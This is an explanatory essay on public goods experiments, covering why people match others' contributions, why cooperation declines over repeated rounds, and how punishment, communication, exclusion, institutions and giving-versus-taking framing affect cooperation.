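Altruism and warm glow can't explain a rising schedule in the token game. A token costs the giver the same amount and benefits the group by the same amount however much others contribute, so a person with either motive would give a constant amount. Researchers have concentrated on three other motives. Reciprocity means returning kindness for kindness, so it depends on what others intended. Inequality aversion means disliking a gap between one's own payoff and others' payoffs, however it arose. Conformity means doing what others do, perhaps because their behaviour reveals a social norm.

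Katuščák and Miklánek separated these by having 191 students fill in four tables, in random order. In each, the student stated how much she would give for each value of a number, whose source differed between tables. In one, the number was the average her partners chose to give. In another, it was still the average of her partners' gifts, but the gifts copied the choices of three people outside the group, so they revealed nothing about her partners' intentions. In a third, a computer set her partners' gifts at random, which left no human behaviour to imitate. In the fourth, the number was random and unrelated to anyone's gift.

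| The student responds to | Motives still possible | Extra tokens given per token | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her partners' own choices | All three | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Gifts copied from outsiders | Conformity, inequality aversion | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Random gifts | Inequality aversion | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Unrelated random numbers | None of the three | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Removing reciprocity made almost no difference. Conformity accounted for about a tenth of the matching, with borderline statistical significance, and inequality aversion accounted for nearly a quarter. About two thirds of the matching remained when the students were responding to meaningless numbers. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this remainder mainly to confusion and anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision.

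To check whether students who filled in four similar tables had just repeated their answers, Katuščák and Miklánek gave other students only the first table or only the last. The unexplained part was still 59%, or 45% among those who understood the instructions well. Researchers still dispute how much of conditional cooperation is confusion. But even if the share is only 45%, a slope of 0.495 would shrink to about 0.27, so social motives would lead people to match roughly a quarter of what others add.

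The part due to inequality aversion probably depends on the price of giving. Everyone receives the same amount from the project, so a player who gives 4 tokens less than the others ends 4 tokens ahead of them. In the Zurich game, each token she adds costs her 0.6 tokens and narrows her lead by 1. She matches fully if each token of advantage bothers her more than losing 0.6 tokens would, and otherwise gives nothing. In Prague the threshold was 0.25 tokens. Baader and colleagues estimated that, on average, a token of advantage bothers people as much as losing 0.41 tokens. A person with that average aversion would match in Prague and free ride in Zurich.

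This simple version of inequality aversion predicts full matching or none, so it doesn't explain why so many people match partially. Discomfort that grows faster as the gap widens would explain partial matching, and so would a norm that people weigh against money. *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* (2023) treats conditional cooperation as an internalised norm of this kind and estimates how much each person cares about following it relative to her earnings.

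Norms may also explain why people care how the others' contributions are distributed, a question that Stephen Cheung took up in 2014 and that can't be answered from a table of averages. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), 120 people stated how much they would contribute when the others' contributions were identical, moderately spread out or widely spread out. Those who ever gave anything contributed an average of 9.09 tokens in the first case, 7.32 in the second and 5.83 in the third. Widely different contributions may leave people unsure what the norm is. But inequality aversion also predicts a fall, because if one of the others gives nothing, each token a player contributes puts her further behind that person, so the result doesn't favour either motive.

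The evidence against reciprocity is more consistent. Baader and colleagues varied how much the first player gave up by cooperating, which should affect how kind the act appears. Only 4 of 68 people, as second player, significantly changed the weight they placed on the first player's payoff in response, even at the lenient 10% level. Katuščák and Miklánek report that Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) attributed two thirds of matching to reciprocity and one third to conformity, but the 2005 experiment did not isolate inequality aversion, which could account for part of the reciprocity share.

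The Prague students responded nearly as strongly to gifts that a computer had imposed on their partners as to gifts that the partners had chosen, so it seems to matter little whether others contribute willingly. If this holds more widely, people who match voluntary contributions should also match contributions that a binding rule requires. Baader and colleagues caution, however, that their game could detect only whether people return kindness, and that people generally care more about returning unkindness.

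## Why does cooperation decline when the game is repeated?

People who play the token game once typically give a little less than half of their tokens, but if they keep playing, they give less and less. One explanation is that people match what others give, but not quite fully, so giving falls from round to round. A rival explanation is that many players were never trying to be generous and gradually learn that giving costs them money. Both would cause the same decline, so economists have had to design experiments to tell them apart.

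### From a half to a quarter in ten rounds

*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) collects results from 237 versions of the game, with 17,940 players. On average, players gave 49% of their money in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less in each later round. At that rate, they would give about 27% in the tenth round.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) reports six ten-round sessions in Zurich, and contributions fell in all of them. They started at about 8 of 20 tokens and dropped by roughly 0.6 tokens a round. In almost every round, players gave less than they said they expected others to give.

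### How matching unravels

Suppose a group has four players. Three of them each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. The three start by giving 10 tokens each. Each of them then sees two gifts of 10 and one of 0, which average 6.7, so she gives 6.7 in the second round. The three give 4.4 each in the third round, 3.0 in the fourth, and about 0.3 by the tenth. They are still matching exactly and are as willing to cooperate as they were at the start, but anyone who saw only the totals would think they had become free riders.

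Gifts can also fall when no player is a free rider. The average Zurich student gave 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token in the others' average gift. If four players all follow this schedule and start at 8 tokens, they give 4.4 in the second round and 2.8 in the third, and settle at about 1.7. That average includes the 23% of students who always gave nothing. Without them the schedule is steeper, but gifts still fall from 8 to 5.6 and then 4.4, and settle at about 2.8.

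Fischbacher and Gächter asked whether such preferences could explain the decline they observed. Their 140 students filled in the table of conditional gifts used in the earlier Zurich experiment. They also played ten rounds in groups that were reshuffled each round, stating each time what they expected the others to give. Half filled in the table before playing, and the rest did so afterwards. The researchers could therefore look up how much each student's table implied she would give in each round, given what she expected from the others.

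Students adjusted their expectations slowly. Each new expectation was a weighted average of the old one (about 57%) and what the others had just given (about 42%). Students usually gave an amount between what their table specified and what they expected from the others, so they were somewhat more generous than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students were trying to raise others' expectations, even though the groups kept changing.

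The researchers then replaced the students with simulated players and changed one ingredient at a time:

| What simulated players give | What they expect from others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what they expect from others | Whatever others gave last round | Gifts stay at 8 |
| Exactly what they expect from others | Expectations that adjust as slowly as the students' did | Almost no decline |
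| What the students' preferences imply | Whatever others gave last round | Gifts fall faster than they really did |
| What the students' preferences imply | Expectations that adjust as slowly as the students' did | Close to the real decline |

Gifts fall because people want to give somewhat less than others do, and expectations fall because gifts fall, so expectations alone don't cause the decline. When the researchers gave every simulated player the same average schedule, the results hardly changed until the last rounds, when the simulated gifts levelled off but the real ones kept falling.

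The close fit in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the simulation's weights from the same ten rounds it reproduces. A bigger problem is that a table of conditional gifts shows what someone would give but not why. A student who wrongly believed that matching the others would earn her more money would fill in the same rising schedule, and the simulation would fit just as well.

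### Learning that giving doesn't pay

That student is the typical player according to the confused learners hypothesis. On this view, most people want to earn money but start out uncertain or mistaken about how, so they give a middling amount. They give less as they see what happens to their earnings.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which gain nothing from contributions. The players divided into the same types as they did with humans, including people who gave more when the computers gave more. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more. The researchers also found that standard control questions don't guarantee understanding, but Fischbacher and Gächter relied on ten such questions to conclude that their students understood the game.

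If players learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when their earnings are easier to interpret. In the token game, a player who gives 5 tokens more than last time loses 3. But if the other three happen to give 10 more between them, she gains 4, and ends up a token richer after giving more. She could easily draw the wrong lesson. Burton-Chellew and West measured how much of the possible variation in a player's earnings is under her own control. With n players and a return of r per token, where r is less than 1, that share is

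(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(n − 1)].

For the token game it is 0.6/1.8, or a third. With twelve players and the same return it is only 12%.

The first test involved 216 people in Oxford who didn't know they were playing a public goods game. They put coins into a virtual "black box" and got some back, unaware that other people's coins affected the result. When players controlled 43% of the variation, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When they controlled only 11% or 12%, contributions ended at just over 50%. The participants can't have been retaliating against free riders, so the familiar decline can occur without any social motive.

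In the 237 published games too, contributions fell faster when players had more control over their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games in which players got back more than one token for each token they gave. Both selfish and altruistic players should have given everything in these games, but players started by giving only 66% of their tokens.

One weakness of the comparison across games is that it assumes the mix of types doesn't depend on group size or the return on giving. Baader and colleagues found that fewer people cooperate conditionally when cooperating costs them more. If so, gifts should fall faster in games with low returns even if everyone understands the rules. The effect of group size is harder to explain this way. Burton-Chellew and West also tried models in which players respond to unfairness or to the benefits of giving, and all of them fitted the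 data worse than learning did.

Other evidence suggests that learning can't fully explain the decline. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information, and found that simple learning could not generate the usual pattern of contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter point to an experiment in which James Andreoni restarted the game after contributions had fallen, and cooperation resumed. If contributions had fallen only because people learned that giving loses money, they should have stayed low after the restart. But people might have learned something else, for instance that giving is worthwhile early on because it encourages others. That belief, though mistaken, would also lead them to give more after a restart.

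### Showing players one kind of feedback at a time

In most experiments, players see both what the others gave and what they earned, so researchers can't tell which of the two players respond to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* by varying what each group saw after every round. Their 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, played nine rounds of the token game in fixed groups of four.

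| Shown after each round | Number of groups | Fall per round, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Groups that saw only their own earnings went from giving 49% to 18%, while those that saw only contributions went from 47% to 29%. When players could already see contributions, showing them their own earnings too made giving fall about 1.5 points a round faster (second and fourth rows). A player who understands the game can calculate her earnings from what everyone gave, so many players evidently hadn't done the calculation or didn't know how to.

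Burton-Chellew and Guérin also call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, but the evidence for this is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw each other's contributions than in groups that saw nothing. Only 21 groups saw nothing, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 2.2 points faster to half a point slower. It includes an effect of 2 points a round, which would be larger than the effect of showing earnings. Learning from earnings also doesn't prove that a player is selfish, because someone who wants to help the group but has underestimated the cost will also give less once she sees it.

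The same participants played one round with computers before the main game and another afterwards. In the first computer round, 82% gave something, and the average gift was 41% of their money, not far below what they later gave to humans. In the second, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback they had seen. Disappointment with other people can't explain why they gave less to a computer the second time. The first average may be close to what they gave humans partly because everyone played the computer round first, and some may have carried the number over.

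At the end, only 25% correctly answered that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what others contribute. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54% of those who answered said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% to help the group even at their own expense.

### The dispute of 2024

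Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that the confusion came from poor instructions. They ran two experiments with extra training, in which people played with computers or with humans. The mix of types now differed between play with computers and play with humans, and people gave significantly more to humans. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences play the crucial role and that people who still gave to computers were probably following a social norm.

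Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that the training hadn't removed the confusion. They focused on how Wang's team measured understanding. Wang's team asked players how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units, and only 2.5% to 4% got it wrong. But when players in the second experiment answered the 2016 study's question, whether the best amount depends on what others contribute, 74% got it wrong.

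Strømland and colleagues point out that someone can answer the first question correctly and still believe that her gift will influence what others give in the same round. That belief would make a purely selfish person cooperate. Wang's team thought the 2016 question was not directly relevant, and players might have been thinking about later rounds when they answered it. But when Burton-Chellew and Guérin specified a game "played for one round only", 72% of their participants still answered incorrectly.

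Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang's team had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so it couldn't show that training reduced confusion. They added that players still gave substantial amounts to computers, and that people can misunderstand what is best for themselves or for the group. Someone who misunderstands what is best for the group may give too little, so confusion doesn't always inflate cooperation.

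Wang's team answered both letters, in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. They maintained that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation and should try to minimise it. That is good advice for designing an experiment, but it doesn't settle how much confusion there was in the hundreds of experiments economists have already run.

#### A newer test

Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, offer another reason why people appear to match. A table that asks for a separate gift at every level may suggest to players that the experimenter wants the answers to vary. To make the game as easy to understand as they could, the researchers used pairs instead of groups of four, printed every possible payoff, and checked each person's quiz answers individually. They then let some of their 259 participants avoid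 the table by naming one fixed gift or by leaving the amount to chance within a range, while others had to fill it in.

| | Had to fill in the table | Could avoid the table |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, when responding to a partner's gift | 65.0% | 39.7% |
| Conditional cooperators, when responding to a random number | 28.6% | 4.6% |

Random answers alone would make 5.4% look like conditional cooperators, so the 4.6% in the last cell is what one would expect if nobody wanted to match a meaningless number. The 39.7% is therefore probably the cleanest estimate so far of how many people match on purpose in a game they understand. It is well below the half to two thirds that earlier experiments reported, but much too large for confusion to explain. However, it comes from a single decision, so it doesn't show how long the willingness to match lasts.

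### Reciprocators who stop reciprocating

The unravelling explanation requires people to stay equally willing to match others' gifts as those gifts get smaller. Fischbacher and Gächter thought this willingness was stable, since students who filled in the table after ten rounds answered much like those who filled it in before. But each student filled it in only once, either before or after the rounds.

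Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had 134 participants in Trento play a game in pairs for ten rounds, with a new random partner each round. The first player could send 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which the experimenter tripled, and the second could then do the same in return. In every round, each participant stated how she would respond to each of the three possible transfers. Someone whose willingness to match was stable would give the same three answers every time, however badly her partners behaved.

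Most people who began by matching others' contributions exactly did not keep doing so. Andreozzi and colleagues counted a person's initial strategy as stable if it was also their most common one in the last five rounds. By this measure, only 29.6% of initial exact matchers were stable, compared with 77.1% of initial unconditional defectors. Exact matchers often became defectors, while the reverse almost never happened. Changing expectations explained part of the shift, but after accounting for them, the odds of someone choosing a conditionally cooperative strategy still fell by about a sixth each round.

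Andreozzi and colleagues tested whether matchers gave up because they discovered how many others were defectors. They showed some participants their partner's full strategy, including how the partner would have responded to transfers nobody made. This made no difference, which suggests that people were instead learning that matching doesn't pay when they won't knowingly meet the same partner again. All of them had passed a comprehension test and played four practice rounds, so if they were learning, these standard checks hadn't detected what they still had to learn. They may also have cooperated strategically at first and stopped as the end approached, since with ten rounds and a limited pool of partners, some pairs met more than once.

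### What if the players understand the game from the start?

A selfish player who understands the token game has nothing to learn, so she gives nothing in the first round. If most of the decline comes from confused players learning the game, well-informed parties would start at the low level students reach by the end, rather than decline to it more slowly. Rome and Greece, with analysts to work out their interests, would give 4 each in the first year, and the 49% that students give at the start wouldn't predict what governments do. Rome and Greece would give more only if they expected to gain from it later or if a rule bound them.

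If gifts decline because people match incompletely, they will decline even among people who understand the game. Suppose Rome and Greece begin at the efficient 6 each, and each then gives 90% of what the other gave the year before, unless its own interest calls for more. They give 5.4 in the second year, 4.9 in the third and 4.4 in the fourth, and by the fifth they are back at about 4. The same happens if both are willing to match in full but each underestimates the other's contribution by a tenth. Cooperation among parties like these lasts only if they match exactly and see each other's contributions accurately, as in the first row of Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, where gifts never fell.

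In the Trento results, experience turned matchers into defectors, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that experienced parties will keep matching out of goodwill. But those students dealt with anonymous strangers, and a student who stopped reciprocating rarely suffered for it. Rome and Greece know each other and will still be neighbours next year, so experience could teach them that continuing to match is in their interest.

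## What keeps cooperation from declining?

In the token game, a player who is angry with a free rider can only respond by giving less, which hurts the other givers as much as the free rider. Experimenters have tried letting her fine the free rider, talk to him beforehand, leave him out of the group, or join a body that can fine its members. If the players expect to keep meeting, the threat to stop giving may be enough to sustain cooperation.

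### Letting players punish each other

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) added a second stage to each round of the token game. After seeing what everyone had given, each player could assign punishment points to the others, and each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each and later points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total. The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew which round would be the last.

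| Average gift, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Even mild punishment makes free riding unprofitable. If three players give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, she earns 44 instead of 32. If each of the others then spends one token to assign her one punishment point, her earnings fall by 30%, to 30.8, so she would have earned more by giving. Actual punishment was harsher: in the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which would reduce 44 tokens to about 14. A player who learns only from her earnings would learn to give, so punishment can work whether contributions normally fall because of confusion or because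 of incomplete matching.

But a selfish player would never pay to punish someone she won't knowingly meet again, so the threat depends on people who punish at a loss. Fehr and Gächter think anger motivates these people. They asked other students to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 when the rest gave between 14 and 18, and the students rated their anger at an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale.

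#### What punishment costs

Punishment costs money for both the punisher and the person punished. In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. By the tenth round, groups with punishment earned about 20% more than those without it if their members stayed the same, and about 10% more if members were reshuffled, because people gave more and rarely needed punishing.

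That late gain doesn't appear everywhere. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) covers 360 versions of the game, played by 7,100 people, that varied 14 features such as group size, length and whether players could talk. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody gives and 1 means everyone gives everything. In a second set of games, efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68. Depending on the version, punishment raised efficiency by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%. The average result may be poor partly because these players gave 73% without any punishment, about twice as much as Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, so there was less free riding to prevent.

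Whether players could talk was more than three times as informative as any other feature of the game for predicting the effect of punishment. The price and severity of punishment hardly helped. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk.

Punishment may also do lasting damage when players fund their contributions from earlier earnings. In *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) let players carry their earnings into the next round. After 20 rounds, groups that could punish were not significantly richer than groups that couldn't. With only nine groups of each kind, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

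#### Punishing the generous

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the token game in fixed groups, with and without punishment. Here are average gifts in five of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
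| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment significantly raised contributions in only 11 of the 16 cities, and some of those 11 results were weak. The cities differed little in how harshly students punished free riders. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. Students gave less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

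Revenge is a likely motive for punishing high contributors, because students spent more on it in the round after they were punished themselves. This antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. With one sample of students per city, it's hard to tell whether these conditions cause antisocial punishment or merely accompany it.

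#### Striking back

Herrmann's students could only guess who had punished them when they wanted revenge. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage in which players learned who had punished them and could punish them in return. Contributions in his six fixed groups averaged 8.4 tokens, compared with 3.5 without punishment, but fell to 2.7 by the final round. Players punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, and only 30% of punished players gave more in the next round, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups.

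Contributions held up better in a longer experiment. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) had groups play 30 rounds, with ten groups in each condition. Players gave an average of 12.6 tokens when they could punish and retaliate, 13.5 when they could punish but not retaliate, and 5.2 when they couldn't punish. Contributions may have held up despite retaliation because bystanders could punish a player for retaliating, which the 2004 rules didn't allow. But losses from feuds offset most of the gain from higher contributions. In the second half, players earned 24.3 tokens a round with retaliation, 27.7 with one-way punishment and 22.7 with no punishment, and the difference between 24.3 and 22.7 wasn't significant.

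### Talking first

Communication greatly increases cooperation, even though a promise to give 20 tokens changes nobody's payoffs and so should make no difference to selfish players who understand the game. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If people's cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Communication also helped more in larger groups.

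By comparison, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) estimated the effect of punishment at 0.70 and of rewards at 0.51, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The estimates for talk and punishment come from different sets of experiments, so they don't show that talk works better. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of six decades of research, found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation more than the other features it examined.

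Promises may work because some people dislike breaking them. Suppose all four players promise to give 20 tokens. A player who expects the others to give theirs can gain 12 tokens by holding on to her own. She will keep her promise only if breaking it would bother her more than forgoing those 12 tokens. People differ in how much this bothers them, so groups will probably keep their promises only in part, and less often as the gain from breaking them grows.

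But much of the benefit of talk may come from helping people judge who will cooperate, rather than from binding them to do so. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributed about 74% of this to people recognising who was likely to cooperate and acting accordingly, which leaves about 15 points for promises and the greater closeness people feel after talking. If this is right, talk will help less when parties already know each other's intentions or can't infer them from a conversation.

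### Choosing partners

If people can recognise cooperators, they may do better still by grouping with them. In the earlier example, one free rider led three exact matchers to cut their contributions from 10 tokens to almost nothing. Without him, they would go on giving 10 each and earn 22 tokens a round, even in a smaller group.

Chaudhuri lists this kind of sorting among the ways to sustain cooperation without fines. There is also a hint of its effect in Nikiforakis's experiment, where the one group that largely kept cooperating despite the threat of retaliation consisted of four people who had started with similar contributions.

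Exclusion also gives selfish players a reason to contribute. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), players could vote members out of their group, and contributions rose to nearly everything the players had. Expulsion hurts in the laboratory because expelled players lose their share of the group's project. But a true public good is, by definition, one that nobody can be excluded from. If countries expel a free rider from a climate treaty, that country still benefits from a stable climate, so the others would have to exclude it from something else it values.

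### Founding a body that fines its members

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players could set up a body that would penalise any member who didn't contribute everything. Each player first said whether she was willing to join. The willing players were told how many they were, then voted on whether to create the body, which required a unanimous vote. Members shared its costs, and outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

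In the token game, three members who give 20 tokens each would each earn 24, minus their share of the costs. If the costs are small, this is more than the 20 they would get if nobody gave. The outsider would earn 44. Selfish players should therefore accept a body of three and let the fourth free ride. But the participants often refused, and most of the bodies they did set up included everyone. Being able to form a body raised both contributions and earnings.

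If the three refuse to go ahead without the fourth player, they each give up nearly 4 tokens when she stays out. But refusing also changes her choice. If the others will go ahead without her, she gets 44 tokens by staying out and 32 by joining, so she stays out. If they won't, staying out gets her only 20, so she joins.

*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, a simulation by Flores and Han (2024), also supports bodies that include nearly everyone. Simulated players in groups of five could sign a commitment that took effect only if enough of them signed, and signatories who then gave nothing paid a fine. Cooperation did best when the commitment required four or five signatures and the fine was heavy. The players copied successful neighbours, so the result is evidence about which strategies spread by imitation, but only weak evidence about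 how people or governments would vote.

### Expecting to meet again

Players who expect more rounds can make the same threat as Rome and Greece, to stop cooperating for good after any lapse. In the token game, all four players give 20 tokens each until someone gives less, and keep everything from then on. The threat is consistent with self-interest in one respect, because no player gains by giving once nobody else is giving.

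Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Full cooperation pays 32 tokens in every round, while cheating pays 44 once and 20 in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

32/(1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 32 ≥ 44 − 24δ, so δ must be at least 12/24, or one half. The threshold is one half because a cheater gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round. δ includes the chance that there will be a next round. A player who values future tokens at 90% of present ones, but sees only an even chance of another round, has a δ of 0.45 and will cheat.

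Slow observation raises the minimum, as it did for the two countries. If the others take k rounds to notice, the cheater collects 44 tokens k times, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/2. Noisy observation raises it too. Let q be the chance that the others detect cheating in a given round, and let f be the chance that they wrongly conclude someone has cheated when nobody has. Cheating then raises the risk of collapse by only q − f, and false alarms make continued cooperation less valuable in the first place. The condition becomes

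δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

| What the others can observe | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| Cheating, at once and without error | 0.50 |
| Cheating, after two rounds | 0.71 |
| Cheating, after five rounds | 0.87 |
| Cheating, with a 50% chance each round | 0.67 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a false alarm | 0.77 |

If false alarms are at least half as likely as detection, no δ below 1 is enough to deter cheating. Even when the threat does deter cheating, a 10% chance of a false alarm in each round means that cooperation lasts only about ten rounds on average. The players could limit the damage from mistakes by agreeing to stop cooperating for two rounds and then start again. But this milder threat deters less, and with perfect observation the minimum δ would rise from 0.50 to 0.62.

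The threat has two other weaknesses. Carrying it out hurts the three loyal players as much as the cheater, so all four would gain by agreeing to forgive a lapse. A player who expects this has less reason to give. Also, meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each player expects the others to give nothing, none of them gains by giving, however patient they are.

### Which remedies need an authority?

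Talk and the threat to stop cooperating don't need an authority above the players, though the threat does need reliable information about who gave what. Peer punishment doesn't formally need an authority either, but the experimenter partly acts as one by ensuring that players can't refuse a fine and, in most versions, can't find out who imposed it. Excluding free riders requires someone who can keep them out.

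A sanctioning body needs the most power, because it has to collect fines from members who would rather quit. In Kosfeld's experiment, players could create one by consent, but the computer enforced the penalties. Parties without a common authority could come closer to that kind of enforcement by depositing money in advance with someone they all trust, who would keep any cheater's deposit.

Sanctions from a central authority don't seem to raise contributions more than sanctions from peers do. Balliet and colleagues had predicted that an authority's sanctions would work less well, because people might suspect its motives, but they found no difference. Their comparison measures cooperation but not the cost of punishment, and the case for an authority depends more on that cost. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the harm done by antisocial punishment helps explain why modern societies leave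 punishment to the state, and Nikiforakis concludes that when people can retaliate, they often need an independent enforcer.

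## Is refraining from taking harder to sustain than giving?

In the experiments described so far, players started with tokens and decided how many to give. A government that limits fishing, cuts emissions or holds back AI development instead leaves alone a benefit it could take. Experimenters can change the task from giving to refraining from taking without changing anyone's payoffs. When they do, people usually cooperate less and match each other less.

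### The same game with a full account

Suppose the common project in the four-player game starts with 80 tokens and the players start with none. Each player can withdraw up to 20. A withdrawn token pays 1 to whoever takes it, and a token left in the project still pays 0.4 to each of the four. If w is a player's own withdrawal, her payoff is

w + 0.4 × (80 − the sum of all four withdrawals).

Let g = 20 − w be the number of her 20 tokens that she leaves in the project. Then w = 20 − g, and the project holds the sum of all four players' g's. Her payoff becomes 20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four g's), the formula for the giving game. Each outcome gives the same payoffs as before, for example 32 each if nobody withdraws anything.

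A selfish player who understands the rules therefore gives nothing in the giving version and takes everything in the taking version. Economists call these the provision game and the maintenance game, and in the maintenance game they count a token left in the project as a contribution. Cooperation might seem easier to sustain in the maintenance game, since players start from full cooperation and people tend to stick with the status quo.

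### Changing the words or moving the tokens

James Andreoni began this line of research in 1995, when he found that people cooperated less if the game was described negatively than if it was described positively. In experiments of this kind, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) explain in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, the instructions stress either that contributing helps the others or that not contributing harms them. In *Destructive behavior in a Fragile Public Good game* (2014), players could either add to a public good or take from it, and positive framing led to fewer destructive decisions.

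In *Doing good or doing harm*, Khadjavi and Lange (2014) kept the wording neutral and varied where the tokens started. Their 160 students in Hamburg played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Contributions averaged 7.7 tokens when players could only give and 4.4 when they could only withdraw. Khadjavi and Lange present this as a replication of Andreoni's finding. The direction is the same, but Andreoni varied what the instructions emphasised. The evidence is also borderline, because only 20 groups played these two versions and comparing the group averages gives p = 0.056 on one test and 0.27 on another.

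In a third version, the account started with 32 tokens and each player with 12. Players could add up to 12 tokens or withdraw up to 8, so they could still reach every outcome of the other two versions. Contributions averaged 7.2 tokens, almost as many as in the pure giving game, so the chance to take is not enough to reduce average cooperation. It may matter more that players in a pure taking game can't do anything that looks like giving. But contributions varied more than in the giving game. Players chose the most selfish option in 45% of decisions, compared with 34% in the giving game, so the remaining contributions must have been higher on average.

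Other results are mixed. Ramalingam, Morales and Walker (2018), in *Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas*, cite a 2015 survey by Cox and Stoddard in which eight of the ten papers that found a difference found more cooperation with giving than with taking, though that count leaves out papers that found no difference. Three studies of games played once, including one by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues (2013), found slightly more cooperation with giving, but the differences weren't statistically significant. When Cox and colleagues had players move in turn, cooperation was significantly lower with taking. The second player can respond to what the first has done, so the difference may lie in how people respond to each other.

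### Seven hundred students in Nottingham

The largest laboratory comparison, *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017), tested that possibility directly. In it, 704 students played either the giving or the taking version of the four-player game above. 288 made a single decision, 256 played 27 rounds in groups that changed every round, and 160 played 27 rounds in fixed groups. The students in the repeated games didn't know how many rounds there would be, so they couldn't plan to cheat in the last one.

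| Tokens in the project, out of 80 | Taking | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| Changing groups, first round | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| Changing groups, average of all rounds | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Fixed groups, first round | 27.7 | 41.3 |
| Fixed groups, average of all rounds | 10.6 | 16.9 |

The project started full in the taking game but still ended up smaller than in the giving game. In changing groups, the gap soon closed because cooperation collapsed in both games. In fixed groups, the gap lasted longer, but the supplement to the 2017 study shows it was no longer statistically significant in the last nine rounds (8.7 tokens against 14.3, p = 0.18).

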